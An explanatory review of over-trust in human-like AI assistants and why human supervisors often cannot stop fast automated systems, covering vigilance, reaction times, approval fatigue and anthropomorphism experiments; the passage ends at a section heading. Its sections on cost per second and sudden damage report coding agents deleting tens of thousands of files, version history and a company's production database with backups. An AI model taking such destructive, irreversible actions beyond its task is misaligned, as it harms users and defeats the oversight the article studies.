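# Over-trust in human-like AI assistants and the limits of human intervention in fast automated systems

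## Trust, reliance and human control: the basic ideas

Over-trust in an AI assistant is trust that goes beyond what the assistant's reliability justifies. Researchers studied the problem long before today's chatbots, mostly in cockpits, on ships and in industrial plants, where people supervise machines that normally run by themselves. Unlike those machines, AI assistants converse in ordinary language, often under a name and in the first person, which may lead people to credit them with understanding and good intentions. Many also work as AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by themselves, such as editing files or sending email, and may do so faster than the person in charge can read. Developers and regulators commonly count on that person to catch mistakes. A person who trusts the assistant too much may take longer to notice a fault, and a faster system can do more damage in the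 meantime.

### Two early observations

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that people can interrupt any machine they have built whenever they like. Machines already acted much faster than people on a limited range of tasks, he wrote, so a person might not work out what a machine was doing until long after it had finished. He warned that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified" because people act slowly. He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall but may hit it before reacting.

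Wiener also distinguished between having the means to stop a machine and knowing when to stop it. He compared a lack of this information to ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the body gets no signals about its own position, so the patient cannot stand. An off switch supplies only the means, and with a machine that handles incoming data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The danger depends on how fast the process runs relative to how fast news of trouble reaches somebody who can act, so even a slow machine can be dangerous. In another of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

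Six years later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described one of the first chatbots in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, cut the sentence into pieces around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. It could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and it could do the same with any other words after "I am". The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. ELIZA's users likewise assumed that the program had a purpose and background knowledge.

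The story that made ELIZA famous comes from *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and asked him to leave the room. He concluded in a 1976 book that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024).

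That is a strong conclusion to draw from thin evidence. Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a problem and act as if they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of what looked like delusion may have been role-play. The Eliza Archaeology project has found differing versions of the best-known ELIZA dialogue, with signs of editing before publication, and has not identified the user or the secretary. The secretary also did not rely on ELIZA for anything, since it offered no facts or advice that could be wrong. Her request suggests that a person can confide in a program while knowing what it is, but not whether she would have believed what it told her. Weizenbaum suspected that the illusion that a program understands might lead people to think its judgment is sound. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) take up that suspicion for today's chatbots in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism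 in LLMs*.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with automated systems, defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the act of following the system's output, accepting it, or not checking it. Reliance also depends on things other than trust. An operator may trust a system but not have time to switch it on, or may doubt it but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in their own ability. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. In one experiment that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%, although the scale would lead one to expect high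 scorers to detect fewer.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting an output that is wrong.

Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and a user accepts all its answers. Over 1,000 questions, the user accepts 100 wrong answers and so over-relies on the assistant 100 times. The user also over-trusts the assistant if they believe it is right 99% of the time, but not if they believe it is right 90% of the time. A user with the correct estimate may still have good reason to accept every answer. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the user cannot check them, accepting every answer gives 90% correct. Overruling the assistant on a random tenth of the questions lowers this to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), because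 the user has no information about which answers are wrong.

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and a reliable check is possible. If the effort of checking is *c* and the harm from an uncaught error is *L*, measured on the same scale, then checking is worthwhile when 0.1 × *L* is greater than *c*, that is, when the harm is more than ten times the effort. This will rarely be true for a film recommendation and nearly always for a command that deletes a company's records. Lee and See make the same point about operators in control rooms. Monitoring that weighs the effort of looking against the chance of failure can be the best available strategy, even though it misses some failures. The number of errors people accept therefore does not by itself prove that they are being foolish.

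Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of question, which an average does not show. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 questions are routine and the assistant gets 99% of them right, but it gets only 54% of the other 200 right. It still answers 900 correctly, but 92 of its 100 errors are on the 200 unusual questions, so a user who knew this could find most of the errors by checking a fifth of the answers. Lee and See use the word resolution for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity for how closely that trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Lowering a person's trust does not in itself improve either. Their advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

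Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). Purpose plays the part that benevolence plays in trust between people. Human-like design could matter because users may take a chatbot's warm and attentive manner as evidence of good intentions. That manner is easy to notice, whereas few users understand how the chatbot works or keep track of its mistakes. Surface features can influence trust even when they are unrelated to quality. In one study that the review cites, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy.

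### Why people treat machines socially

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, began to test whether people apply social rules to computers. In the talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that even people with much computer experience did. For example, they judged computers by the rule that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself.

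The best-known of these experiments tested whether people are polite to computers. People usually give a kinder answer to someone who asks "How did I do?" than to a third party who asks how that person did. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass and colleagues had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then evaluate it. Some answered on that computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper. Those who answered on the computer they had worked with rated it more positively, and agreed with one another more, than either of the other groups. A second study with 30 people found the same for computers that spoke. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass drew on this line of research to make the sweeping claim that people respond to computers and television just as they respond to other people.

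Sixty people in two studies, each split three ways, are a modest basis for that claim, and later work has narrowed it. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a review from Google DeepMind, describes more recent studies in which people adjusted how socially they behaved to human-like cues, such as a voice or a face, rather than applying one social script to all technology. The narrower claim is more useful to a designer because it implies that changing the cues will change the response. It still concerns manners, though, and giving a computer a generous rating carries none of the risk of acting on its wrong answer.

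Why would anyone respond this way to a machine? The most widely used account is a theory of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or understanding to things that are not human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, wanted to explain why people do this at some times and not at others, and proposed three psychological causes:

- Knowledge about humans comes to mind easily, and people apply it to anything that seems to fit. The theory's term for this is elicited agent knowledge.
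- People want to understand and explain the behaviour of whatever they are dealing with, and human motives offer a ready explanation. This is effectance motivation.
- People want company, and lacking it, may find it in things. This is sociality motivation.

The theory implies that the same cue will affect people differently. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw a vaguely humanoid robot as more human-like after researchers had made them more aware of their loneliness. An AI assistant could plausibly act on all three causes at once, because it talks like a person, does things its user cannot easily explain, and is available at any hour. But the theory covers only when people see something human in a machine, not whether they will then believe what it tells them.

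Language may be an especially strong cue. Reinecke and colleagues describe a study in which infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which answered in beeps. The box did not look like any person or animal they knew, yet when it turned left or right, the infants followed its "gaze" as they would a person's. A chatbot converses far more than the box did. Designers add some human-like cues on purpose (a name, a voice, a typing indicator), while others come from training the system on text that people wrote. Researchers can remove the name and the voice, but the assistant still uses language, so an experiment on human-like design can usually compare only a more human-like assistant with a less human-like one.

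### The proposed chain from cue to over-reliance

Together, these ideas suggest that human-like cues lead people to perceive a mind in a system, which makes them trust it more and therefore rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Reinecke and colleagues propose roughly this path for students who use chatbots. They present the last part as an expectation about language models, not an established finding.

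Each link needs its own evidence. To show that a cue changes how much mind people perceive, an experimenter has to vary the cue and hold the rest of the system constant. The link from perceived mind to trust is harder to establish because much of the evidence is correlational. Users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa who describe it in human terms also tend to trust it, but the cause could run the other way, with people growing fond of a product because it has worked well for them. Studies of self-driving cars give stronger evidence about cause. People trusted the cars more when designers gave them a name, a voice and a gender, but the reason could be clearer communication rather than a perceived mind. We can't tell from either finding whether people would have accepted a mistake. To learn that, a researcher has to plant errors and count how many of them people accept.

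The effect can also be the opposite of what the theory predicts. Akbulut and colleagues note that very human-like robots sometimes repel people, and that in health care they can make patients ashamed and less willing to disclose important information. Even when a cue raises reliance, the result is not always harmful. Reinecke and colleagues mention students who would have done better academically had they trusted a chatbot's answers more. If an experiment counts only the wrong answers people accepted, and not the right ones they rejected, researchers cannot tell whether a design makes people gullible or more willing to use a good tool.

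### Over-trust in machines with no human-like features

People over-trusted machines long before machines could hold a conversation. The cases that open Lee and See's review include two involving automated systems that had not been given personalities. In one, pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320. In the other, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground.

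Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over other available evidence. Complacency is a failure to monitor a machine closely, usually because it has worked well so far. The experiments that Lee and See summarize show that complacency depends heavily on what else a person has to do. People whose only task was to watch an automated system caught almost all of its failures. People missed many more when they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. Researchers got the same result when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, so inexperience or an unrealistically high fault rate is unlikely to explain it. In another experiment, handing the monitoring task back to people for ten minutes substantially improved their detection of later failures.

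Human-like design therefore cannot fully explain over-trust, because people also often over-trust reliable machines that are dull and silent. Researchers need to measure how much human-like features add. Lee and See suspected that they add something. They warned that using speech to turn a system into a conversational partner may create false expectations and so misplaced trust, and they urged designers to evaluate any such feature carefully. This was a sensible guess in 2004, when few such systems existed.

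Poor monitoring has a cause besides trust. In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that supervising an automated system is close to impossible as designers usually set up the job. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Automation then removes the practice that taking over requires. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so after years of watching, an experienced operator can be no better than an inexperienced one when something unusual goes wrong and they have to take over.

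Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this. When people who only watch a system lose awareness and skill, researchers call it the out-of-the-loop problem. Watching attentively doesn't solve it, because people can't keep it up. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happened. That limit may not apply to people who follow an AI agent, because they have to keep up with a large amount of fast-moving text rather than wait for rare signals. The loss of skill from lack of practice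 seems more likely to apply to them.

Bainbridge's argument about speed applies most directly to fast automated systems. Plants install computers because computers decide faster than people and take more factors into account. For the same reason, no operator can check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look broadly acceptable. If people must follow the details, Bainbridge wrote, the computer has to work by methods and at a pace that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She argued that the response to failures that unfold within seconds must be automatic, with no role for the operator. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

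These problems limit what better-calibrated trust can achieve. A supervisor who distrusts a system may look at it more often, but still lacks the practice to take over and is too slow to check what it does.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system must wait for their approval before it acts, and on the loop when the system acts on its own while the person watches and can interrupt. Writers often use "human in the loop" for both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions with different purposes. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorizes consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses can serve as further training data. The user of an AI agent may end up filling all three roles while trying to do their own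 work.

The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose an agent is about to send an email to the wrong customer. If its user is in the loop, the agent doesn't send the email until they answer an approval prompt, a request for permission before the agent acts. If the user is on the loop, the agent sends the email unless they object in time.

An agent that waits for approval can go no faster than its user, but if it asks often enough, it produces what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, so it establishes that the danger is plausible but not how common it is. Still, the mechanism fits Wiener's comparison with ataxia, because a prompt lets the user stop an action without providing the information needed to decide, such as how the step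 fits into the agent's plan or what will follow from it. Human-like design could make this worse if users accept a confident, friendly explanation instead of checking.

Many agents mix the two arrangements, asking permission for some actions and taking others freely, so one person moves between being in the loop and on the loop during a single task. Neither position guarantees what lawyers and philosophers call meaningful human control, which requires that people can understand, direct and stop a system, and are answerable for it. A person on the loop must also act within the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of a fault and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. If an agent deletes a folder two seconds after displaying the command, and its user needs ten seconds to read and understand that command, the user cannot save the folder, even if they distrust the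 agent.

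## How much time a person has to stop a fast system

To stop a machine that has gone wrong, a person has to notice the fault, work out what it is, decide what to do and do it. The machine may then take a while to stop. If *B* is the time budget, the person prevents the harm only when

noticing + diagnosing + deciding + acting + delay before the stop takes effect < *B*

This model is an illustration, since in practice the stages overlap and people go back and forth between them. Safety engineers still make much the same comparison. In its 2007 guidance on fires at nuclear plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises plants to compare the time available with the time staff need to diagnose the problem, travel to the equipment, operate it and confirm that it responded. Staff rehearse the job to get a realistic figure. A rehearsal has no smoke and probably no locked doors or faulty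 radios, so the NRC calls for extra time. One NRC exercise suggested doubling the rehearsed time, so that a ten-minute job would have twenty minutes available, but the NRC offers this as an example, not a rule.

If staff cannot finish in time, the plant can reorganize the work or rely on something else, such as automatic fire suppression. An American nuclear standard, ANS-58.8, helps determine whether an operator may carry out a safety action or it must be automatic, according to the catalogue of the standards seller GlobalSpec.

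A person who has enough time to stop a system may still fail to do so. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that engineers typically assume a one-in-ten chance that an operator will fail to take the correct action when needed, even in a well-designed system.

### Reaction times

The fastest response psychologists measure is simple reaction time, in which a person waits for one known signal and presses one button. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) tested 1,469 adults with a bull's-eye that flashed on a screen every one to two seconds. The average response took 0.23 seconds. Detecting the bull's-eye took about 0.13 seconds of this, and pressing the button took the rest. Other large studies have found averages of up to 0.4 seconds, partly because ordinary computers add delays.

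Having to choose between two responses more than doubles reaction time. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a companion experiment in which 1,466 adults pressed one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. They took 0.55 seconds on average and pressed the wrong button about 6% of the time. The youngest group averaged 0.47 seconds and the oldest, aged 59 to 65, averaged 0.59.

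More options take longer still. Hick's law, which the psychologist William Hick proposed in 1952, relates reaction time *T* to the number *n* of equally likely signals, each with its own response:

*T* = *a* + *b* × log₂ *n*

The constants *a* and *b* are measured for each task. Each doubling of the number of signals adds *b* to the reaction time. *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020) reports that *b* was about 0.2 seconds in Hick's own experiment, which used up to ten lamps with a key for each. Going from two lamps to eight is two doublings, so it adds about 0.4 seconds.

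The constant *b* shrinks with practice. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, two months of training cut it from 0.073 to 0.023 seconds. Larger sets of signals also slow people partly because each signal appears less often and is therefore less familiar. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van 't Wout (2017) kept some signals equally frequent and recent whatever the size of the set, and the effect of set size for those signals fell by about two-thirds. Emergency signals are almost always unfamiliar, so people are likely to respond to them more slowly.

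Liu and colleagues argue that Hick's law rarely applies to real interfaces, where people must search the screen and decide. They also point out that the law doesn't support the popular advice to split a long list of options into smaller ones. Two successive choices among four options take 2*a* + 4*b*, which is longer than the *a* + 4*b* for one choice among 16. By this reasoning, a stop button should not be inside a menu.

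All these responses take less than a second, but they come from people who were paying attention, knew what signal to expect and had practised responding to it. Someone supervising an AI agent rarely has all three advantages.

### Diagnosing an unexpected fault

Drivers generally need a few seconds to take over from an automated car, even when an alert makes it clear that they have to. A person who first has to work out what is wrong needs longer, and how much longer depends on the fault.

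In *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987) timed operating crews from the LaSalle nuclear plant in simulated accidents, separating diagnosis (realizing there was a problem and choosing a response) from the physical action. They hoped to predict diagnosis times from instructors' and operators' judgments of each problem's difficulty, but the judgments were inconsistent and had little or no relation to the times. Instead, they grouped similar actions and fitted ten curves, each giving the probability that a crew would not have diagnosed the problem by a given time.

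Two lessons seem to apply to AI agents. Diagnosis time varies, so a plan that works for the average person will fail for many others. Trained operators and their instructors could not predict which problems would take longest, so a company's guess about how quickly its staff would catch a runaway agent is probably unreliable too. The company would learn more by staging a fault and timing the response.

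Weston and colleagues also measured time from a clear cue, such as an alarm, and their crews had training and written procedures. The user of an AI agent may have only a scrolling log. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make much the same point as Wiener, that a person must know when to stop a system as well as be able to stop it. A user watching a log may not realize in time that the system needs to be stopped.

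Software has one advantage over reactors and aircraft because a user can often pause an agent first and diagnose the problem afterwards, whereas a pilot cannot pause an aircraft. When a pause does little harm, the user can act on a suspicion and skip most of the diagnosis before stopping the agent.

### What each second costs

If a fault does damage at a steady rate, the damage done before the system stops is that rate multiplied by the total delay. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (2026), which reports that a coding agent deleted a developer's working files, gives a realistic rate. The story relies on the developer's own post, which has since been deleted, but the calculation only needs a plausible rate.

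An agent that deletes 48,000 files in 103 seconds deletes about 466 a second. A person who stops it after 20 seconds has lost about 9,300 files. Even someone who could react in 0.23 seconds, the time it takes to react to a bull's-eye, would lose more than 100.

Suppose that, of the 20 seconds, a person spends eight noticing the problem, eight diagnosing it, two deciding what to do and one acting, and the agent takes one more to stop. An alarm that cut noticing to one second would save about 3,300 files. A better stop button could save no more than 466, because acting takes only one second. The table lists what design can do at each stage.

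| Stage | Time needed | What a better interface can do | What it cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.13 seconds for an expected flash; no upper limit if nobody is looking | Sound an alarm | Somebody has to be there and take it seriously |
| Diagnosing | Depends on the fault | Show which files the agent is changing, and why | Reading and understanding |
| Deciding | About 0.3 seconds for a practised choice between two buttons | Offer a cheap pause, with a rule to use it when in doubt | Weighing the costs where a pause is risky |
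| Acting | About 0.1 seconds with a finger on the button | Keep one stop button always in view | The movement itself |
| Stop taking effect | Depends on the system | Make the agent work in small batches | Commands already carried out |

An alarm also needs a rule for what counts as wrong, and that rule would have been hard to write here because deleting files was part of the agent's job. It was clearing out a test copy of the project, so a developer watching a stream of deletions would have seen roughly what they expected. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), a Ukrainian news report, the agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which it was supposed to delete about 7,300.

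An automatic limit of 7,300 deletions would have allowed the real job to finish. If the agent deleted all 55,550 files at a steady rate over the same 103 seconds, it would have hit the limit after about 14 seconds. That is faster than the person in the example, but the agent could already have deleted thousands of the wrong files.

### Rare faults and long watches

Noticing is the stage most likely to fail altogether, because people are poor at watching for rare events. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study this ability, which psychologists call vigilance, in the 1940s because of concern that radar operators were missing signals late in their watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Over two hours, they missed more double steps after the first half-hour than during it. The half-hour limit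 that Bainbridge cited comes from this research.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. People missed about 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, probably because people who almost never find anything learn to give up sooner.

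Making a system more reliable still reduces the number of faults that slip through, but by less than the drop in the fault rate, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. At those rates, 1,000 pictures would contain 500 targets in the first case, of which people would miss 35, and ten targets in the second, of which they would miss three. The number of targets falls by a factor of 50, but the number missed falls by a factor of only about 12.

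Medical software raises the same difficulty. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that more accurate decision support makes clinicians less able to catch its failures. In experiments it discusses, some participants made errors even after opening the information that would have shown the software was wrong. Lee and See described two conditions for complacency, a usually reliable system and competing tasks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds a third, the end of a shift. Someone using a good coding agent on a busy afternoon may well meet all three.

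### Where over-trust enters

Trust affects the model mainly by changing how often the user checks the agent. If the user checks every ten seconds, a fault that starts at a random moment goes unseen for five seconds on average. At 466 files a second, about 2,300 files are lost in that time. A user who trusts the agent more and checks once a minute takes 30 seconds on average to see the fault, and loses about 14,000 files. A user who is away at lunch loses all of them. In the reported case, according to InternetUA, the agent told the developer about the problem only after it had finished. Looking away is over-trust only if the user believes the agent is safer than it is.

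A person who does look may still explain away what they see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists had the image in front of them, so a faster alert would not have helped. The experiment measured accuracy, not delay, but in the model, failing to recognize an error is equivalent to never finishing the diagnosis.

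### Sudden, slow and reversible damage

Multiplying a rate by a delay assumes that damage builds up steadily, but sometimes it happens all at once. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of the software company PocketOS with a single request to a cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Unless the provider allowed its customer to cancel the request, a person could have prevented the deletion only by acting before the agent sent it, for example by denying the agent access to the backups.

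A slow fault leaves plenty of time to intervene but can be hard to notice. If an agent corrupts one customer record every ten minutes, no single error may look alarming, but after six weeks it will have corrupted about 6,000 records. Reaction time and most advice about stop buttons are irrelevant to such a fault, because somebody has to look for patterns across many records to find it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from oversight that uses data gathered over days or weeks to prevent future harm.

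Delay matters much less when people can undo the damage, for example by restoring 9,300 files from a backup in five minutes. But a normally reversible action may become irreversible if the agent can also damage the means of undoing it. Software developers usually keep earlier versions of their files in a system called Git. In the file-deletion case, the agent damaged the project's Git records too, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable. The developer's critics complained that there was no copy elsewhere. In the model, a backup that the agent can delete does not count as a way to undo the damage.

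### Agents that wait for approval

When an agent waits for approval, the user has no fixed deadline for each request but can check only a limited number of them. If the agent raises 100 approval prompts an hour and a careful check takes a minute, the user can check at most 60, so at least 40 go unchecked. Dividing the hour evenly would leave 36 seconds for each prompt, which is too short for a careful check.

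That is the best case, in which the user does nothing else all hour. A user who can spare ten minutes an hour checks ten prompts and leaves 90 unchecked. A user who reads every prompt before approving it falls behind by 40 prompts an hour if the agent can carry on with other work while it waits for approval. After an eight-hour day, 320 prompts would be waiting, and checking them would take more than five hours.

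Delays build up before a person reaches full capacity, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. Suppose one person checks requests that arrive at random from many agents, and each check takes exactly a minute, so the person can handle at most 60 an hour. By a standard result in queueing theory, the average request waits two and a half minutes at 50 requests an hour and nine and a half minutes at 57. People use agents because they are fast, so the person will feel pressure to shorten these waits by approving requests faster.

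Harmful prompts are harder to catch when they are rare. Suppose one of the 100 prompts is harmful and the user carefully checks a random 60, so there is a 60% chance that they check the harmful one. If people miss 30% of rare harmful prompts even when they check, the same rate at which they missed rare objects in the picture searches, the chance of catching it falls to 42% (0.6 × 0.7). The miss rate for approval prompts could be quite different, since reading a command is not like searching a picture, but any miss rate above zero would bring the chance below 60%.

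A user could check every request if the agent asked about only the riskiest 30 of its 100 actions an hour. The user would never see the other 70, so whoever or whatever selects the 30 has to recognize any harmful action.

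## Experiments on human-like assistants

To test the effects of human-like design, researchers give people different versions of the same assistant, for example one with a name and a friendly tone and one without. Most researchers then ask people how much they trust the assistant. Fewer measure what people do, and very few plant wrong answers and count how many of them people accept.

Other researchers experiment on the models themselves by training them to sound warmer and counting their mistakes. A likeable assistant could harm users because they believe it more readily, because it is wrong more often, or both.

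### Stated trust

Experiments on self-driving cars had already shown that a name, a voice and a gender can raise trust. Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested speech and the word "I" with 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90, who used what appeared to be a language model. Some people only read its answers and others also heard them, and the answers used either "I" or "the system". People who heard the answers saw the system as more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings and lowered perceived risk, but in only one context. (It can have the opposite effect when it introduces an expression of doubt.)

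A voice doesn't make information any truer, so this is a plausible route to over-trust. But the participants were only giving ratings.

Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, also measured behaviour. They asked 100 people, recruited online in Japan, to identify the emotions in photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants could answer themselves or leave it to a partner described as an AI, a robot or a human. The partner did not exist. A label such as "AI employee" is the same kind of cue as these descriptions. In the statistical analysis, people trusted the human partner slightly more than the two machines, but did not rely on it significantly more. The trust result is also fragile, because the human's average rating was higher than the robot's but not the AI's. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 3.66 for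 the human, 3.72 for the AI and 3.30 for the robot.

The partner's speed mattered far more. Before each choice, participants saw how long the partner would take, from 1 to 20 seconds, and the longer the wait, the less they trusted and used the partner. If people respond to AI agents in the same way, they may trust faster agents more while having less time to step in.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) found that no human-like cue or combination of cues significantly changed people's trust in a chatbot that gave investment advice. They had 1,256 people, more than 90% of them from the United States, ask the chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photograph of a human or a picture of a computer, was called "David" or a bot with a number, and wrote in a friendly or procedural style. The friendly style raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed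 by only 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, the photograph by 0.20 points, and the name by essentially nothing.

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism indirectly lowers perceived risk by raising trust. They base this on a separate analysis of how human-like each participant thought the chatbot was. People who saw it as more human-like did trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. But the researchers assigned only the cues, not how human-like people found the chatbot, and someone who likes chatbots may rate one as both human-like and trustworthy whatever it is called. The indirect effect through trust is also only part of the relationship. Overall, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like thought its recommendation slightly riskier (a correlation of 0.10), most strongly among those who said they knew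 about finance.

Reani and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found anthropomorphism reliably raises trust in robots. Robots have bodies, and many move, so the result may not apply to chat assistants.

### Seeming clever and seeming to feel

People who see a mind in a machine may think that it reasons well, that it has feelings, or both. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* that a model's presentation influences which of these capacities people see in it.

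How much people rely on a language model appears to depend on which mental states they attribute to it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people what mental states they attributed to a language model, then gave them a task in which they could revise their decisions after seeing the model's advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence were much more likely to take its advice. People who thought it more conscious were not, and those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took its advice less.

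This is evidence against the simple theory that any sign of a mind increases reliance. The evidence is again correlational, so it can't show that making a chatbot seem emotional would cause people to ignore it. But it suggests that designers and regulators should pay more attention to cues that make an assistant look competent than to cues that make it look alive.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found a similar split in more than 2,000 conversations. Competence predicted how much people trusted a model but not how human-like they thought it was. Warmth and cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what another person is thinking, predicted both. The effects were stronger in conversations about personal matters, such as relationships, than in those about objective topics.

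### One chatbot in ten countries

Most of this research comes from a few rich countries, mainly Western ones. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people from ten countries, all of whom knew they were talking to a chatbot. In the first, 1,100 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. Almost 68% rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it conscious.

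When the same people described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. By comparison, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view, and 23% its speed. Many of those who chose "conscious" on the questionnaire may not have considered the matter until the researchers raised it.

The second experiment varied the chatbot's design for 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each participant used a chatbot with one, both or neither of two sets of cues. The first set gave the chatbot a human emoji, a local name ("Alex" in English), an informal tone and replies that varied in length and speed. The second made it warm and empathetic, with follow-up questions and a personality that adapted to the user's style.

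The version with both bundles scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the plainest version on a five-point scale. Its users also wrote more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues report a Cohen's *d* of 0.25 for this effect, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the amounts people wrote follow a bell curve, somebody who used the human-like version had about a 57% chance of writing more than somebody who used the plain one.

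Making the chatbot more human-like did not measurably increase trust. Participants played a trust game with real incentives, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. In the usual form of this game, the entrusted points are multiplied and the partner decides how many to return. People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (*d* = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.20 or more in either direction. The design also did not change ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence, which the researchers think may explain the result. That explanation fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that perceived intelligence is associated with taking advice.

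This is good evidence that a friendly design does not automatically make people trust a chatbot more. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because participants did not have to judge answers that might be wrong. Whether people entrust points to a partner depends mostly on how generous they expect it to be, and a person could keep their points and still believe everything the chatbot said about food.

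#### Differences between countries

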